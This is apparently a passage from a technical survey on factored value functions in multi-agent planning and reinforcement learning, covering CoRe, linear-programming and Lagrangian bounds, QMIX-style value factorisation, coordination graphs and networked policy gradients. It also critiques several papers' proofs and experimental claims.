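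How tight the sum is depends on which agent holds each reward. Suppose the team in the helper example faces its decision at the next step. If the helper holds both components, its graph allows only one action, but the bound is computed as if the agent it helps is in need, so it is 1 in every joint state. If agents 1 and 3 each hold their own component, each graph includes its agent's need, but the bound is computed as if the helper comes to both, so it is $s_1+s_3$. The first bound is too high when nobody needs help, and the second is too high when both agents do. The smaller of the two equals $\max(s_1,s_3)$, the true value. Scharpff and colleagues found that spreading the rewards evenly worked well for road maintenance, but they leave open which rule is best in general.

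### The search

CoRe, short for conditional return policy search, explores joint actions depth first from the starting state. For each joint action, it averages the upper and lower bounds over the possible next states, weighted by probability. It discards a joint action if its upper bound is no higher than another's lower bound.

CoRe also looks for agents that have finished interacting. At each point it links every pair of agents that could still earn or lose a shared reward, and plans separately for each connected group. The groups' optimal values can be summed because no remaining reward depends on more than one group. If an agent has no links left, its own graph already shows this, and CoRe keeps only that agent's best action from there on.

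A small example from the paper shows both devices. Two agents each have actions $a$, $b$ and $c$, and can use each action once within two steps. Agent 2's action $c$ has two possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The agents interact only if both take $a$ at the same time. The shared reward then depends on a random feature of agent 1's next state, and is assigned to agent 2. The first step has nine joint actions and twelve possible joint results, which the two graphs represent with three and four local states.

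Suppose both agents begin with $b$. If agent 1 then takes $a$ and agent 2 takes $c$, they do not interact, and the graphs give the exact expected return, 12.5. If both take $a$, agent 2's graph doesn't contain the probabilities of agent 1's random feature, so it only bounds the return between 13 and 16. Because even the lower bound exceeds 12.5, CoRe drops the first option without evaluating it further. If agent 1 begins with $b$ and agent 2 with $a$, agent 2 has used up its only interacting action, so CoRe plans the last step for each agent separately.

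### How far the exact method scales

Scharpff and colleagues tested CoRe on 1,200 road maintenance problems with two to four contractors, three jobs each and horizons of five to ten steps. They mainly compared it with SPUDD, an earlier solver that stores values in decision diagrams and coordinates every joint decision. Each solver had 30 minutes per problem. CoRe failed on 3.4% of the problems that SPUDD solved, while SPUDD failed on 63.9% of those that CoRe solved, which implies that CoRe solved about 2.7 times as many problems. CoRe was also faster on almost all the problems that both solved.

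Most of the gain seems to come from the graphs. Without pruning, CoRe evaluated roughly a tenth as many joint actions as ordinary dynamic programming and could solve some problems with four contractors, which SPUDD could not. Pruning further reduced the number of joint actions evaluated, though the reduction varied a good deal between problems.

In a second test, the first action of agent $k$ interacted with the first actions of agents $2k$ and $2k+1$, so the interactions formed a tree. Earlier methods had not gone beyond five agents, but CoRe solved about a quarter of the problems with ten agents and a horizon of four steps.

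That still leaves three quarters unsolved at a very short horizon. The graphs are compact, but the search runs over joint states, which multiply for as long as the agents remain linked. Road maintenance suits the method because each job happens once and its interactions then end permanently. Helpers who face new calls at every step would stay linked, however few agents each reward involved. CoRe also needs transition independence, because each agent's graph lists that agent's possible next states regardless of what the others did. Scharpff and colleagues suggest that extra branches could handle a few dependent transitions, and that stopping the search early would give an approximate plan with a known error.

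### Forcing the value into a sum

The approximate methods choose a set of basis functions with small scopes and look for weights that make their weighted sum close to the value. Koller and Parr did this in 1999 for a fixed policy. Their algorithm takes an additive function, computes the value one step earlier, replaces the result with a nearby additive function, and repeats. The backward step takes little computation for a given action, because the expected next value of a basis function depends only on the variables that influence its scope. The replacement, called a projection, introduces the error.

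For the helper example, the best additive fit is the one given earlier, $\tfrac14+\tfrac12 s_1+\tfrac12 s_3$, with an error of ¼ in every joint state. The four-term test shows that no additive function has a smaller maximum error. The test gives −1 for the true value and 0 for any additive function, so the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be ¼ or more.

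The value function for a longer chain of helpers is close to additive. With $k$ agents who may need help, the value is $\sum_i s_i-\prod_i s_i$, so the sum $\sum_i s_i$ is correct in every joint state except the one where everybody needs help. The sum of single-agent functions that minimises the largest error is off by at most $(k-1)/(2k)$. For $k=10$ that is 0.45, while the value can be as high as 9. Koller and Parr would call this value function nearly additive, even though it is about as strong a counterexample to exact factoring as there could be.

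The definition of "nearby" matters once the planner uses the fit to improve its policy. The 1999 method gives most weight to the states that the current policy visits often. Koller and Parr showed in 2000 that this weighting can keep the planner from settling on a policy, using an example with one agent on a row of four states. The two middle states each give a reward of 1, and a move left or right succeeds with probability 0.9. The planner approximates the value with a parabola. Under the policy "always go right", the agent spends 89% of its time in the last state, so the parabola fits badly at the left end and gives the first state a higher value than the second. The planner then switches to "always go left". By symmetry, the next round switches it back, and the planner alternates between the two policies forever. With equal weight on all four states, it finds the optimal policy, which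 moves toward the middle, in two rounds.

### Linear programs over every state at once

Guestrin and colleagues use max-norm projection, which minimises the largest error over all states, because the standard guarantees for MDPs depend on the largest error and not on an average. They find the weights with a linear program that minimises $\phi$ subject to the error being at most $\phi$ in each joint state. This program is difficult to solve because it has two constraints for every joint state.

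They replace all those constraints with a single constraint that the maximum error over all states is at most $\phi$. Since the error is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few variables, a planner can compute its maximum one variable at a time. Removing a variable combines the functions that contain it into a new table over their other variables. A few linear constraints describe each table, so the size of the program depends on the largest table rather than the number of joint states. For the ring with $n$ computers, the number of constraints grows like $n^2$ instead of $n2^n$. The compact program is smaller only for larger rings. With four computers, it has 204 constraints and 149 variables, while the original has 80 and 5.

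The same device works for approximate linear programming, a method that finds an additive value $\hat V$ without going through a series of policies. It solves

$$\min\sum_s\mu(s)\hat V(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat V(s)\ge\mathbb E\big[R+\gamma\hat V(s')\mid s,a\big]\ \text{ for all }s,a,$$

where the weights $\mu(s)$ express how much each state matters. A function that satisfies the constraints can only fall when we apply the Bellman equation to it, and repeated applications lead down to $V^*$. So $\hat V$ is at least $V^*$ everywhere, and the program pushes it down as far as the additive form allows.

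In the one-step helper example, the best solution depends on the weights. If we weight the joint states by their probabilities, the program returns $s_1+s_3$ when $p+q<1$ and the constant 1 when $p+q>1$. CoRe's bounds gave the same two functions under the two assignments of rewards. The optimal objective is $\min(1,p+q)$, compared with a true average of $p+q-pq$.

Guestrin and colleagues found that policy iteration with max-norm projection tended to give better policies than linear programming for the same basis functions. But linear programming needed so much less computation that they could use more basis functions with it and get better policies.

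### Choosing a joint action by passing messages

Even with an additive value, thirty agents with two actions each have about a billion joint actions to compare at every step. In *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and Parr let the agents find the best one using a coordination graph, which links two agents if some term in the sum depends on both their actions. One agent at a time works out its best reply to each combination of its neighbours' actions, passes on the resulting values, and drops out. The last remaining agent picks its best action, and the others then choose theirs in reverse order.

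The chain with three helpers shows what the messages contain. Agent 4 can help agent 3 or agent 5, both of whom need it. Agent 2 can help agent 1 or 3, and agent 6 can help agent 5 or 7. Agents 2 and 6 each tell agent 4 how many needs their side of the chain can meet, depending on what agent 4 does:

| Agents in need | Agent 4's choice | From agent 2 | From agent 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
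| 3, 5 and 7 | help agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, 5 and 7 | help agent 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | help agent 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | help agent 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

As argued earlier, agent 4's best action depends on the states of agents 1 and 7, but agent 4 does not need to observe either of them. It needs only two numbers from each neighbouring helper, and the same is true of a helper in the middle of a longer chain. The agents can therefore choose an optimal joint action here without full observation, provided they can exchange messages before they act.

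The cost grows exponentially with the induced width of the graph, which is the largest number of agents whose actions a single message must cover. The width is one for a chain, but can approach the size of the team in a densely connected network. Guestrin, Koller and Parr's largest test had thirty agents looking after computers that could make each other fail. For a given network and set of basis functions, planning time grew linearly with the number of agents, except for one combination, whose graph was too wide to handle. The resulting policies earned clearly higher rewards than policies from methods in which agents learn separately from shared rewards or values. These networks have strong transition coupling, which CoRe could not have handled.

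*Context-Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin and colleagues, 2002) lets the graph change with the current state, so agents coordinate only with those relevant to the current decision. CoRe has a stricter condition and separates agents only if they will never interact again.

### Putting a price on shared resources

In a weakly coupled dynamic program, agents share no reward and are linked only by a limit on their actions, as when two helpers have one vehicle. *Relaxations of Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Adelman and Mersereau, 2008) compares approximate linear programming and Lagrangian relaxation as ways of fitting an additive value function to these problems.

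Lagrangian relaxation removes the limit and charges for the resource instead. If the team may use $b$ units per step, it now pays a price $\lambda$ for each unit above $b$ and receives $\lambda$ for each unit it leaves unused. Any plan that respects the limit earns at least as much as before, so the new optimum is an upper bound on the old one. And since nothing now prevents each agent from choosing for itself, the maximum passes through the sum:

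$$V^{\lambda}(s)=\frac{\lambda b}{1-\gamma}+\sum_iV_i^{\lambda}(s_i).$$

The value of the relaxed problem is exactly additive, even though every agent may still observe the full state.

For the mechanic with two machines, the best price is 0.45 per service. A working machine is then worth 5.5 and a broken one 4.5, and the constant term is also 4.5.

| | Both working | One broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|
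| Optimal value | 15.50 | 14.50 | 13.05 |
| Lagrangian bound | 15.50 | 14.50 | 13.50 |

The bound is exact unless both machines are broken. In that state, the relaxed plan would service both at once and pay for the extra visit, but the real mechanic can service only one at a time. Linear programming gives no tighter bound on average. Adelman and Mersereau prove in the *Electronic Companion* to their paper that the two bounds coincide when the limit allows only one active agent at a time and the best price is positive.

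The Lagrangian bound is sometimes looser than this. *Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs with Shared Signals* (Zhang, 2022) cites an example from Adelman and Mersereau in which it exceeds the linear programming bound by an amount proportional to the number of agents. The linear programming bound is never below the optimum, so the Lagrangian bound's error grows at least as fast and has no upper limit.

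This can happen when a shock hits every agent at once. Suppose that $N$ agents each have a helper, that only $N/2$ helpers may go out, and that either all the agents need help or none do, with equal probability. The optimum is $N/4$ on average, but the Lagrangian bound is at least $N/2$ for any multiplier. A high multiplier credits the team for unused places when nobody needs help, while a low one lets too many helpers go out when everybody does. The error is therefore at least $N/4$, as large as the optimum.

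A price that responds to the shock, set to 1 when everyone needs help and 0 otherwise, would remove this error. Zhang studies agents linked by such shared signals, for example the state of a market. If prices depend on the signal's history, the policies are asymptotically optimal under mild conditions as the number of agents grows, but if prices depend only on the current signal, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of agents.

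Zhang also shows that the two upper bounds usually lie close together. Under fairly broad conditions, the difference between them stays below a constant however many agents there are, and for restless bandits and several other standard problems it is zero. The linear program is much harder to solve, so in those cases there is little reason to prefer it. (Both bounds may still be far from the optimum, as they are in the example with the shock.)

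### Is the loss really unbounded?

Scharpff and colleagues give one main reason for avoiding additive approximations: "typically no bounds on the efficiency loss can be given." Several bounds do exist. Let $\epsilon$ be the Bellman error of an additive value, the largest change that one application of the Bellman equation makes to it in any state. A team that looks one step ahead and then relies on this value loses at most

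$$\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the optimum. Both Koller and Parr and Guestrin and colleagues show how to compute $\epsilon$ without listing every state. For policy iteration with max-norm projection, Guestrin and colleagues also bound the loss while the algorithm is still running. The bound has an additional factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and depends on the projection errors so far, with the recent ones counting most.

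The factor of 2 arises because errors can have opposite signs. In the helper example, the additive fit undervalues a state with one need by ¼ and overvalues a state with two needs by ¼. If the team could give up just under ½ of reward one step earlier to make sure that both agents needed help, a planner using the fit would do so, although the second need is worth nothing to a team with one helper.

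In other cases the bound is far too loose. Suppose the helper's team plays the same game at every step, with $\gamma=0.9$ and each need drawn afresh with probability ½. The best additive value has a Bellman error of ¼, so the bound allows a loss of up to 4.5, where the optimal value averages 7.5. The actual loss is zero, because the helper's choice does not affect future needs and looking one step ahead is enough to find the best choice.

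For large teams, the Bellman error can also be hard to compute. Guestrin and colleagues' method requires a compact list of rules that assign actions to states. They build this list by going through the actions one at a time, which is infeasible with a billion joint actions. They give no general guarantee for policies from approximate linear programming, the method that does scale to such teams.

A planner can instead simulate the policy and compare its reward with an upper bound from the linear program or the Lagrangian relaxation. In the repeated helper game, the linear program gives an upper bound of 10 and the policy's reward is 7.5, so the policy is at most 2.5 below the optimum. The complaint by Scharpff and colleagues is therefore fair about what one can promise before solving a problem, but too strong if it means that nobody can bound a policy's loss once they have the policy. Their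 contractors' mechanism requires an optimal plan, so neither kind of bound would be enough for it.

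## Factored value functions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

The planners described so far are given the team's transition probabilities and rewards, but in multi-agent reinforcement learning the team has to estimate the value of its actions from experience. A large team cannot try every joint action in every state, so most methods fix a factored form in advance and fit it to the data. A good fit does not imply that the true value has that form. The most popular forms also let each agent pick its own action without consulting the others.

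Training is usually centralised, with access to every agent's observations and often the full state. During execution, agent $i$ acts on its own history $\tau_i$ of observations and actions.

### Sums, monotonic combinations and pairs

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), introduced in 2017, represent the team's Q-value as a sum with one term per agent:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_iQ_i(\tau_i,a_i).$$

Chen and Peng's theorem implies that, for a fixed policy and individual rewards, a sum of per-agent value functions is exact if each agent's transitions do not depend on the other agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a sum cannot represent tasks in which the value of one agent's action depends on what another agent does.

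QMIX (2018) replaces the sum with a neural network, the mixer, that combines the agents' values and also receives the full state:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=f(Q_1,\dots,Q_n,s),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0.$$

Under the constraint, $Q_{\text{tot}}$ never falls when one agent's value rises. Deep Coordination Graphs (DCG, 2020) uses a sum again, but includes terms for pairs of agents, $Q_{ik}(\tau_i,\tau_k,a_i,a_k)$, so the agents must exchange messages to find the best joint action.

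### When agents can choose alone

VDN and QMIX need no messages because they satisfy the Individual-Global-Max (IGM) condition:

$$\arg\max_a Q_{\text{tot}}(\tau,a)=\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(\tau_1,a_1),\dots,\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(\tau_n,a_n)\Big).$$

If each agent maximises its own function, the team maximises $Q_{\text{tot}}$. For a sum this is immediate, because no joint action can beat the one that makes every term as large as possible; *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) writes out the proof. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) extends the argument to monotonic mixers by changing one agent's action at a time. Each switch to an action with a higher $Q_i$ leaves $Q_{\text{tot}}$ the same or raises it, so the team ends at a maximum. (If several actions tie, the agents need a consistent way to break the tie.)

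The condition restricts the team's choice of actions but not the form of its value function. For example, the two Mars rovers' pictures are worth 1 each but 3 together. The four-term test gives 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, so the value is not a sum of one term per rover, but each rover still does best by taking its picture whatever the other does. QMIX can represent this value exactly. VDN can only approximate it with a sum, but under the closest such sum the best action for both rovers is still to take the picture.

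A value can also fail the condition even if it is a sum of small terms. In the helper example, the Q-value is $s_1$ for "help 1" and $s_3$ for "help 3", which splits along the two reward components. But the best action depends on both needs, and a helper that observes neither must rank its actions the same way in every joint state.

If the centralised optimum's Q-value satisfied IGM in every joint state, the agents' local choices would achieve that optimum, and the team would lose nothing by acting on local information. So wherever the centralised and decentralised optima differ in value, a method that enforces IGM must misrepresent that Q-value in some state. The resulting policy need not be bad. In the example, with uniform exploration, VDN's best fit values "help 1" at $p$ and "help 3" at $q$, up to a shared constant, so it sends the helper to the needier agent, which is the best local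 policy. In general, though, IGM guarantees only that the agents maximise $Q_{\text{tot}}$, not how well their policy does relative to either optimum.

### Early tests on one-shot games

Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained several factored value functions on games in which six agents each act once. In one game, each agent picks one of two sides, and the reward is higher the more evenly the team splits. Swapping the sides doesn't change the reward, so on average neither side is better for any single agent, and a sum of per-agent values contains no useful information. This sum identified about 5 of the 20 best joint actions on average, while a sum over all pairs of agents identified all 20.

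In another game, a team of six agents earns 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram and 0 otherwise. Every factored form failed, including sums over all groups of three agents. The training data consisted of random joint actions, for which the average reward is 0.19 when a given agent sends and 0.94 when it stays idle. All six agents therefore learn to stay idle and earn nothing. A factored sum in which agent 1 gains by sending and the others gain by staying idle would select an optimal joint action, but minimising the squared error does not lead to that sum.

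Larger groups did not always help, either. In a third game, the reward is 6 if everyone chooses a particular action, 0 if only some do, and 3 if nobody does. Sums over pairs found the optimum, but sums over triples missed it even though they fitted the rewards better on average, with a mean squared error of 0.17 instead of 0.25.

### Getting stuck on a worse joint action

In practice, agents mostly take the actions that currently look best and only occasionally explore, so their present choices affect what they learn next. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this feedback. It defines a stable point as a joint action that agents still choose after further training in which they mostly take that action.

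In the earlier game, two agents earn 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$ and 0 otherwise. Under VDN, this game has two such stable points. As before, $b$ looks better to each agent if the other chooses $a$ less than a third of the time. Suppose both agents prefer $b$ but pick an action at random with probability $\varepsilon$. Each then chooses $a$ with probability $\varepsilon/2$, so the team stays at $b$ for any $\varepsilon$ below ⅔. A perfectly trained QMIX has the same two stable points at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

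Several later methods aim to remove the limits of monotonic mixing, but Tao and colleagues find a different weakness in each. WQMIX gives more weight to good joint actions, but Tao and colleagues construct a game in which no weighting makes the optimum stable. QPLEX can represent every value function that satisfies IGM, but it has stable points that are not optimal. In ResQ the optimum is the only stable point, but some equally good fits lead away from it, so a team can find the optimum and then lose it.

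The paper's own method trains in rounds. After each round, it subtracts the payoff of the joint action it has just found from all payoffs and sets negative results to zero. If the two agents have settled on $b$, only the pair $(a,a)$ still has a positive payoff, and any amount of exploration then favours $a$. Each round must improve on the last, so the method reaches the optimum after enough rounds. This optimum is the best joint action for a given joint history, which a team that pooled its observations would choose. The argument does not establish that agents with separate histories can choose it. The method outperformed the others on one-step games, a predator–prey task and StarCraft II battles.

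Another response is to drop the monotonic constraint. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) models the training of QMIX without it as a continuous process. If exploration is approximately greedy and follows the changing value estimates, the unconstrained version reliably finds optimal joint actions in matrix games that also satisfy IGM, and it outperforms monotonic baselines. In other settings, both versions fail.

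### Feeding the full state to the mixer

The theory behind QMIX and QPLEX uses histories, but the usual implementations give the mixer the full state. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the action that maximises a state-dependent value is best for a team that sees the state, but may be a poor choice for a team that does not.

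Marchesini and colleagues prove that QMIX and QPLEX avoid this mismatch. The agents' own functions do not receive the state, and the mixer is monotonic in every state, so the same local choices maximise $Q_{\text{tot}}$ whatever the state is. They could not extend their proof to WQMIX, whose existing proof assumes that the agents see everything. They also show that QPLEX can no longer represent every value that satisfies IGM once the state replaces the joint history.

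Giving the mixer the state can still distort what the agents learn. Suppose exactly one of agents 1 and 3 needs help, and no agent observes which. With probability 0.8 it is agent 1, and helping it earns 1. Otherwise it is agent 3, and helping it earns 3. The helper should go to agent 1, because that earns 0.8 on average and going to agent 3 earns 0.6. A mixer without the state learns these two averages, so the helper chooses correctly.

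A mixer that receives the state can fit each state separately, but it must rank the helper's two actions the same way in both states. If "help 1" ranks higher, the best fit when agent 3 needs help assigns both actions a value of 1.5. With uniform exploration, this gives a mean squared error of $0.2\times2.25=0.45$. The opposite ranking gives only $0.8\times0.25=0.2$. Training therefore sends the helper to agent 3, and the team gets a quarter less reward than it could. The proof by Marchesini and colleagues remains correct, because the helper's choice maximises $Q_{\text{tot}}$ in both states, but it does not guarantee that this choice is the best local one.

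In some experiments, the mixer sometimes performed as well or better when it received a constant or a random vector instead of the state. The benefit of a state-dependent mixer is therefore less certain than its widespread use suggests.

### Coordination graphs with constraints

In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) return to pairwise terms for teams that must also satisfy a constraint, such as avoiding collisions. They assume independent transitions and a reward that is a sum over small groups, called regions, and conclude that the value of a policy is a sum of regional values, $V^\pi(s)=\sum_RV_R^\pi(s_R)$. The conclusion also requires local policies. Their problem meets this requirement because it allows only policies in which each agent's action depends on its own state.

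Their method, CG-CMARL, executes a different kind of policy. For each region $R$, which here is a pair of agents, it learns one Q-function $F_R$ for the main reward, as if the pair were alone, and a second one, $G_R$, that predicts the constraint reward under the first one's preferred actions. During execution, the agents pass messages to maximise

$$\sum_R\big(F_R+\lambda\,G_R\big),$$

where a higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to the constraint. The messages make an agent's action depend on states in other regions, as they did for agent 4 in the chain of helpers. In the one-step helper example without a constraint, the method would send the helper wherever it is needed. That achieves the centralised optimum, but its value is $\max(s_1,s_3)$, which does not split between the regions.

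The paper's Theorem 4.4 bounds the error of the learned sum $\hat Q$:

$$\|\hat Q-Q^*\|_\infty\le\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\epsilon_{\text{MS}}}{1-\gamma}+O\!\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the error from treating the regions separately, $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$ is the error of message passing, which is zero on graphs without loops, and $n$ is the number of samples. $Q^*$ is the action-value function of the centralised optimum, because it is defined by a maximum over joint actions in every state. The theorem therefore does not require local policies, and it allows dependence on other regions. However, it compares the method with a different optimum from the one in the stated problem.

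The proof has a gap. The paper first defines $\beta$ through the difference between choosing separately in each region and choosing jointly, but the proof uses the largest difference between two Bellman operators, one for the true problem and one for sums over regions. These operators give the same result for every sum, so this $\beta$ is always zero. The proof also assumes that the second operator has a fixed point that is itself a sum, and the chain of helpers shows that this is not true in general.

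This matters in the repeated helper game, with $\gamma=0.9$ and each need drawn afresh with probability ½. The game's two regions form a chain, so $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}=0$, and with unlimited data and the second definition of $\beta$, the theorem would guarantee an exact result. But each region learns as if it had the helper to itself. Its learned future reward is 4.5, which gives 9 in total, while the team can achieve only 6.75, so the learned sum is too high by 2.25 everywhere.

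With the first definition, the theorem holds if we average the difference over the possible next states. On average, the predicted value per step is ¼ higher when actions are chosen separately than when they are chosen jointly, so $\beta=\tfrac14\times\tfrac{0.9}{0.1}=2.25$. In general, the error from learning the regions separately is at most $\beta$, without dividing by $1-\gamma$, and here it is exactly $\beta$. The resulting bound on the policy's loss is far too loose, though. It allows a loss of 45 in a game where the return cannot exceed 10, while the actual loss is zero because the error is the same for every action.

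The constraint adds two further problems. When $\lambda$ is positive, the second Q-function's predictions are for a different policy from the one the agents follow. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantees therefore do not strictly apply to the executed policy. They also assume that the best Lagrangian value equals the best value under the constraint, citing a result for constrained MDPs. This equality can fail with local policies. Suppose there is only one state, and two agents each choose 0 or 1 at every step. The team earns 1 when both choose 1, but both must choose 0 at least a quarter of the time. If they randomise independently with fixed probabilities, they earn at most ¼ per step. The Lagrangian value is ¾, which they could reach only by coordinating their choices, for example with a shared coin.

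### What the coordination-graph experiments measured

The experiments use Simple Spread, in which a team of 3 to 10 agents must cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Agents pass through each other, so their transitions are independent. But the reward assumption fails with three or more agents, because coverage depends on the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent, and therefore on the whole team's positions. The method trains each pair on its members' contributions to coverage, which do not add up to the team's reward. The paper counts the discrepancy as part of $\beta$, but the theorem assumes that the regional rewards add up.

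| Agents | Method | Landmarks covered | Colliding pairs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | CG-CMARL, $\lambda=0.2$ | 46.2% | 0.004 |
| 3 | DCG, best coverage | 24.2% | 0.032 |
| 3 | QMIX, best coverage | 7.8% | 0.005 |
| 10 | CG-CMARL, $\lambda=0.2$ | 27.6% | 0.107 |
| 10 | CG-CMARL, $\lambda=2$ | 12.2% | 0.034 |
| 10 | DCG, best coverage | 22.4% | 0.227 |
| 10 | MAPPO, best coverage | 17.4% | 0.039 |
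| 10 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 12.6% | 0.025 |

With three or four agents, CG-CMARL clearly outperforms every baseline. MAPPO learns the agents' policies directly, and MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier for the constraint. Like CG-CMARL, DCG uses pairwise terms and messages, so message passing alone cannot explain why CG-CMARL does better than DCG.

The paper's claim that CG-CMARL dominates all baselines at every team size is too strong. With ten agents, no setting of $\lambda$ matches either MAPPO result in the table on both measures. With six agents, one MAPPO configuration has fewer collisions than any setting of CG-CMARL, although it covers less than 3% of the landmarks. All figures are averages over only two training runs, and the coverage of MAPPO-Lagrangian with ten agents varied widely between them. Coverage with three agents is also inconsistent: it is 70–82% in the text but peaks at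 47.6% in the detailed results.

At $\lambda=1$, the collision rate per pair stays between 0.001 and 0.002 as the team grows from three agents to ten. The paper presents this as evidence that safety does not deteriorate in larger teams, but the agents' radius also shrinks from 0.08 to 0.051, which makes collisions rarer for any method.

### Ignoring rewards an agent cannot reach

In a known network where influence travels at most one link per step, as in *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent can leave out the rewards it cannot affect yet. Let $N_i^{m}$ be the set of agents within $m$ links of agent $i$, including $i$ itself, and let $R_j^t$ be agent $j$'s reward at time $t$. If the team's reward is the average over $n$ agents, agent $i$'s local value is

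$$V_i(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\frac{\gamma^{t+1}}{n}\sum_{j\in N_i^{t+1}}R_j^t\;\Big|\;s\Big].$$

The team's value is $V_i$ plus a remainder that contains all the other rewards. Agent $i$'s policy cannot affect the remainder while the other policies stay fixed, so the gradients with respect to the parameters $\theta_i$ of its policy are equal:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}V=\nabla_{\theta_i}V_i.$$

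Ignoring the remainder loses nothing, even if the team's value does not split between agents. The result depends on local policies. If an agent at the far end of the network could see agent $i$'s state and react to it, agent $i$ would affect distant rewards much sooner. The guarantee also covers only the direction of improvement, so agents that follow the exact gradient may stop at a local policy well below the best local policy, and further still below the centralised optimum.

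In a well-connected network, the local value soon includes most of the team. If each link leads to two new agents and $\gamma=0.9$, the number of rewards doubles at each step while the discount shrinks each one by only 10%, so their total weight grows by a factor of 1.8 per step. The factor $1/n$ keeps the total bounded, but the estimate of the local value becomes nearly as noisy as an estimate of the whole team's value.

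The paper therefore proposes the diffusion value, which splits each reward equally among the agents that can affect it within one step, then splits the shares again and discounts them for each further step. The average of the agents' diffusion values equals the team's value. If one policy gives every agent a higher diffusion value than another policy does, it also gives the team a higher value, but this does not show that either policy is near an optimum.

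Diffusion values do not preserve the gradient. In a row of three agents that each affect themselves and their neighbours, agent 1 receives half of its own immediate reward and a third of agent 2's. If an action raises agent 1's reward by 1 and lowers agent 2's by 1.2, agent 1's diffusion value rises in proportion to $\tfrac12-\tfrac{1.2}3=0.1$, although the team is worse off.

The method nevertheless did well on a firefighting problem with 5,000 firefighters and 10,000 houses. All versions used the same type of policy and differed only in the value that guided training.

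| Value used in training | Average fire level |
|---|---|
| Diffusion value | 2.637 |
| Rewards of the agent and its neighbours | 2.713 |
| Agent's own rewards | 2.964 |
| Whole team's reward | 2.983 |
| None | 3.01 |

More than three quarters of the improvement over the whole team's reward comes from adding the neighbours' rewards. The experiment did not include the local value $V_i$, the only one of these simplifications that provably preserves the gradient. It also had no upper bound on performance, so the results do not show how far the best policy is from either optimum.

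### Cutting off distant agents

The local value leaves out rewards that an agent cannot affect, but estimating it may still require the states of many agents. The exponential-decay condition from *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* allows a further cut. Since agents more than $k$ links away then change agent $j$'s expected total $Q_j$ by at most $c\rho^{k+1}$, we can replace $Q_j$ with its average over their states and actions. The result $\hat Q_j$ depends only on agents within $k$ links, and

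$$|Q_j-\hat Q_j|\le c\rho^{k+1}.$$

For agent $i$'s gradient, we can then use $\hat Q_j$ for the agents within $k$ links and drop the rest. The dropped totals vary by at most $c\rho^{k+1}$ with agent $i$'s action, and a quantity that does not vary with that action contributes nothing to its gradient. If $L$ bounds the gradient of the logarithm of agent $i$'s action probabilities, the error in its policy gradient is at most

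$$\frac{L\,c\,\rho^{k+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Consider a row of agents with ten states each, $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1. With $k=2$, the table for a typical agent covers the states of five agents, which have 100,000 combinations. Discounting alone gives $c=10$ and $\rho=0.9$, so the error in $\hat Q_j$ could be as large as 7.3, although the discounted total reward cannot exceed 10. If interactions are weak enough for $\rho=0.2$ with the same $c$, the bound falls to 0.08. The gradient error is then at most $73L$ in the first case and $0.8L$ in the second, while the gradient itself is at most $100L$. A table over a small neighbourhood is therefore safe only if influence between agents fades much faster than discounting alone guarantees.

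These bounds compare the truncated gradient with the true gradient over local policies. They guarantee that learning can end near a point where no small change to the agents' local policies helps, but they do not limit how far that point is from the best local policy or the centralised optimum. The two agents who both settle on $b$ are at such a point with no truncation error, and they receive half the reward they could.
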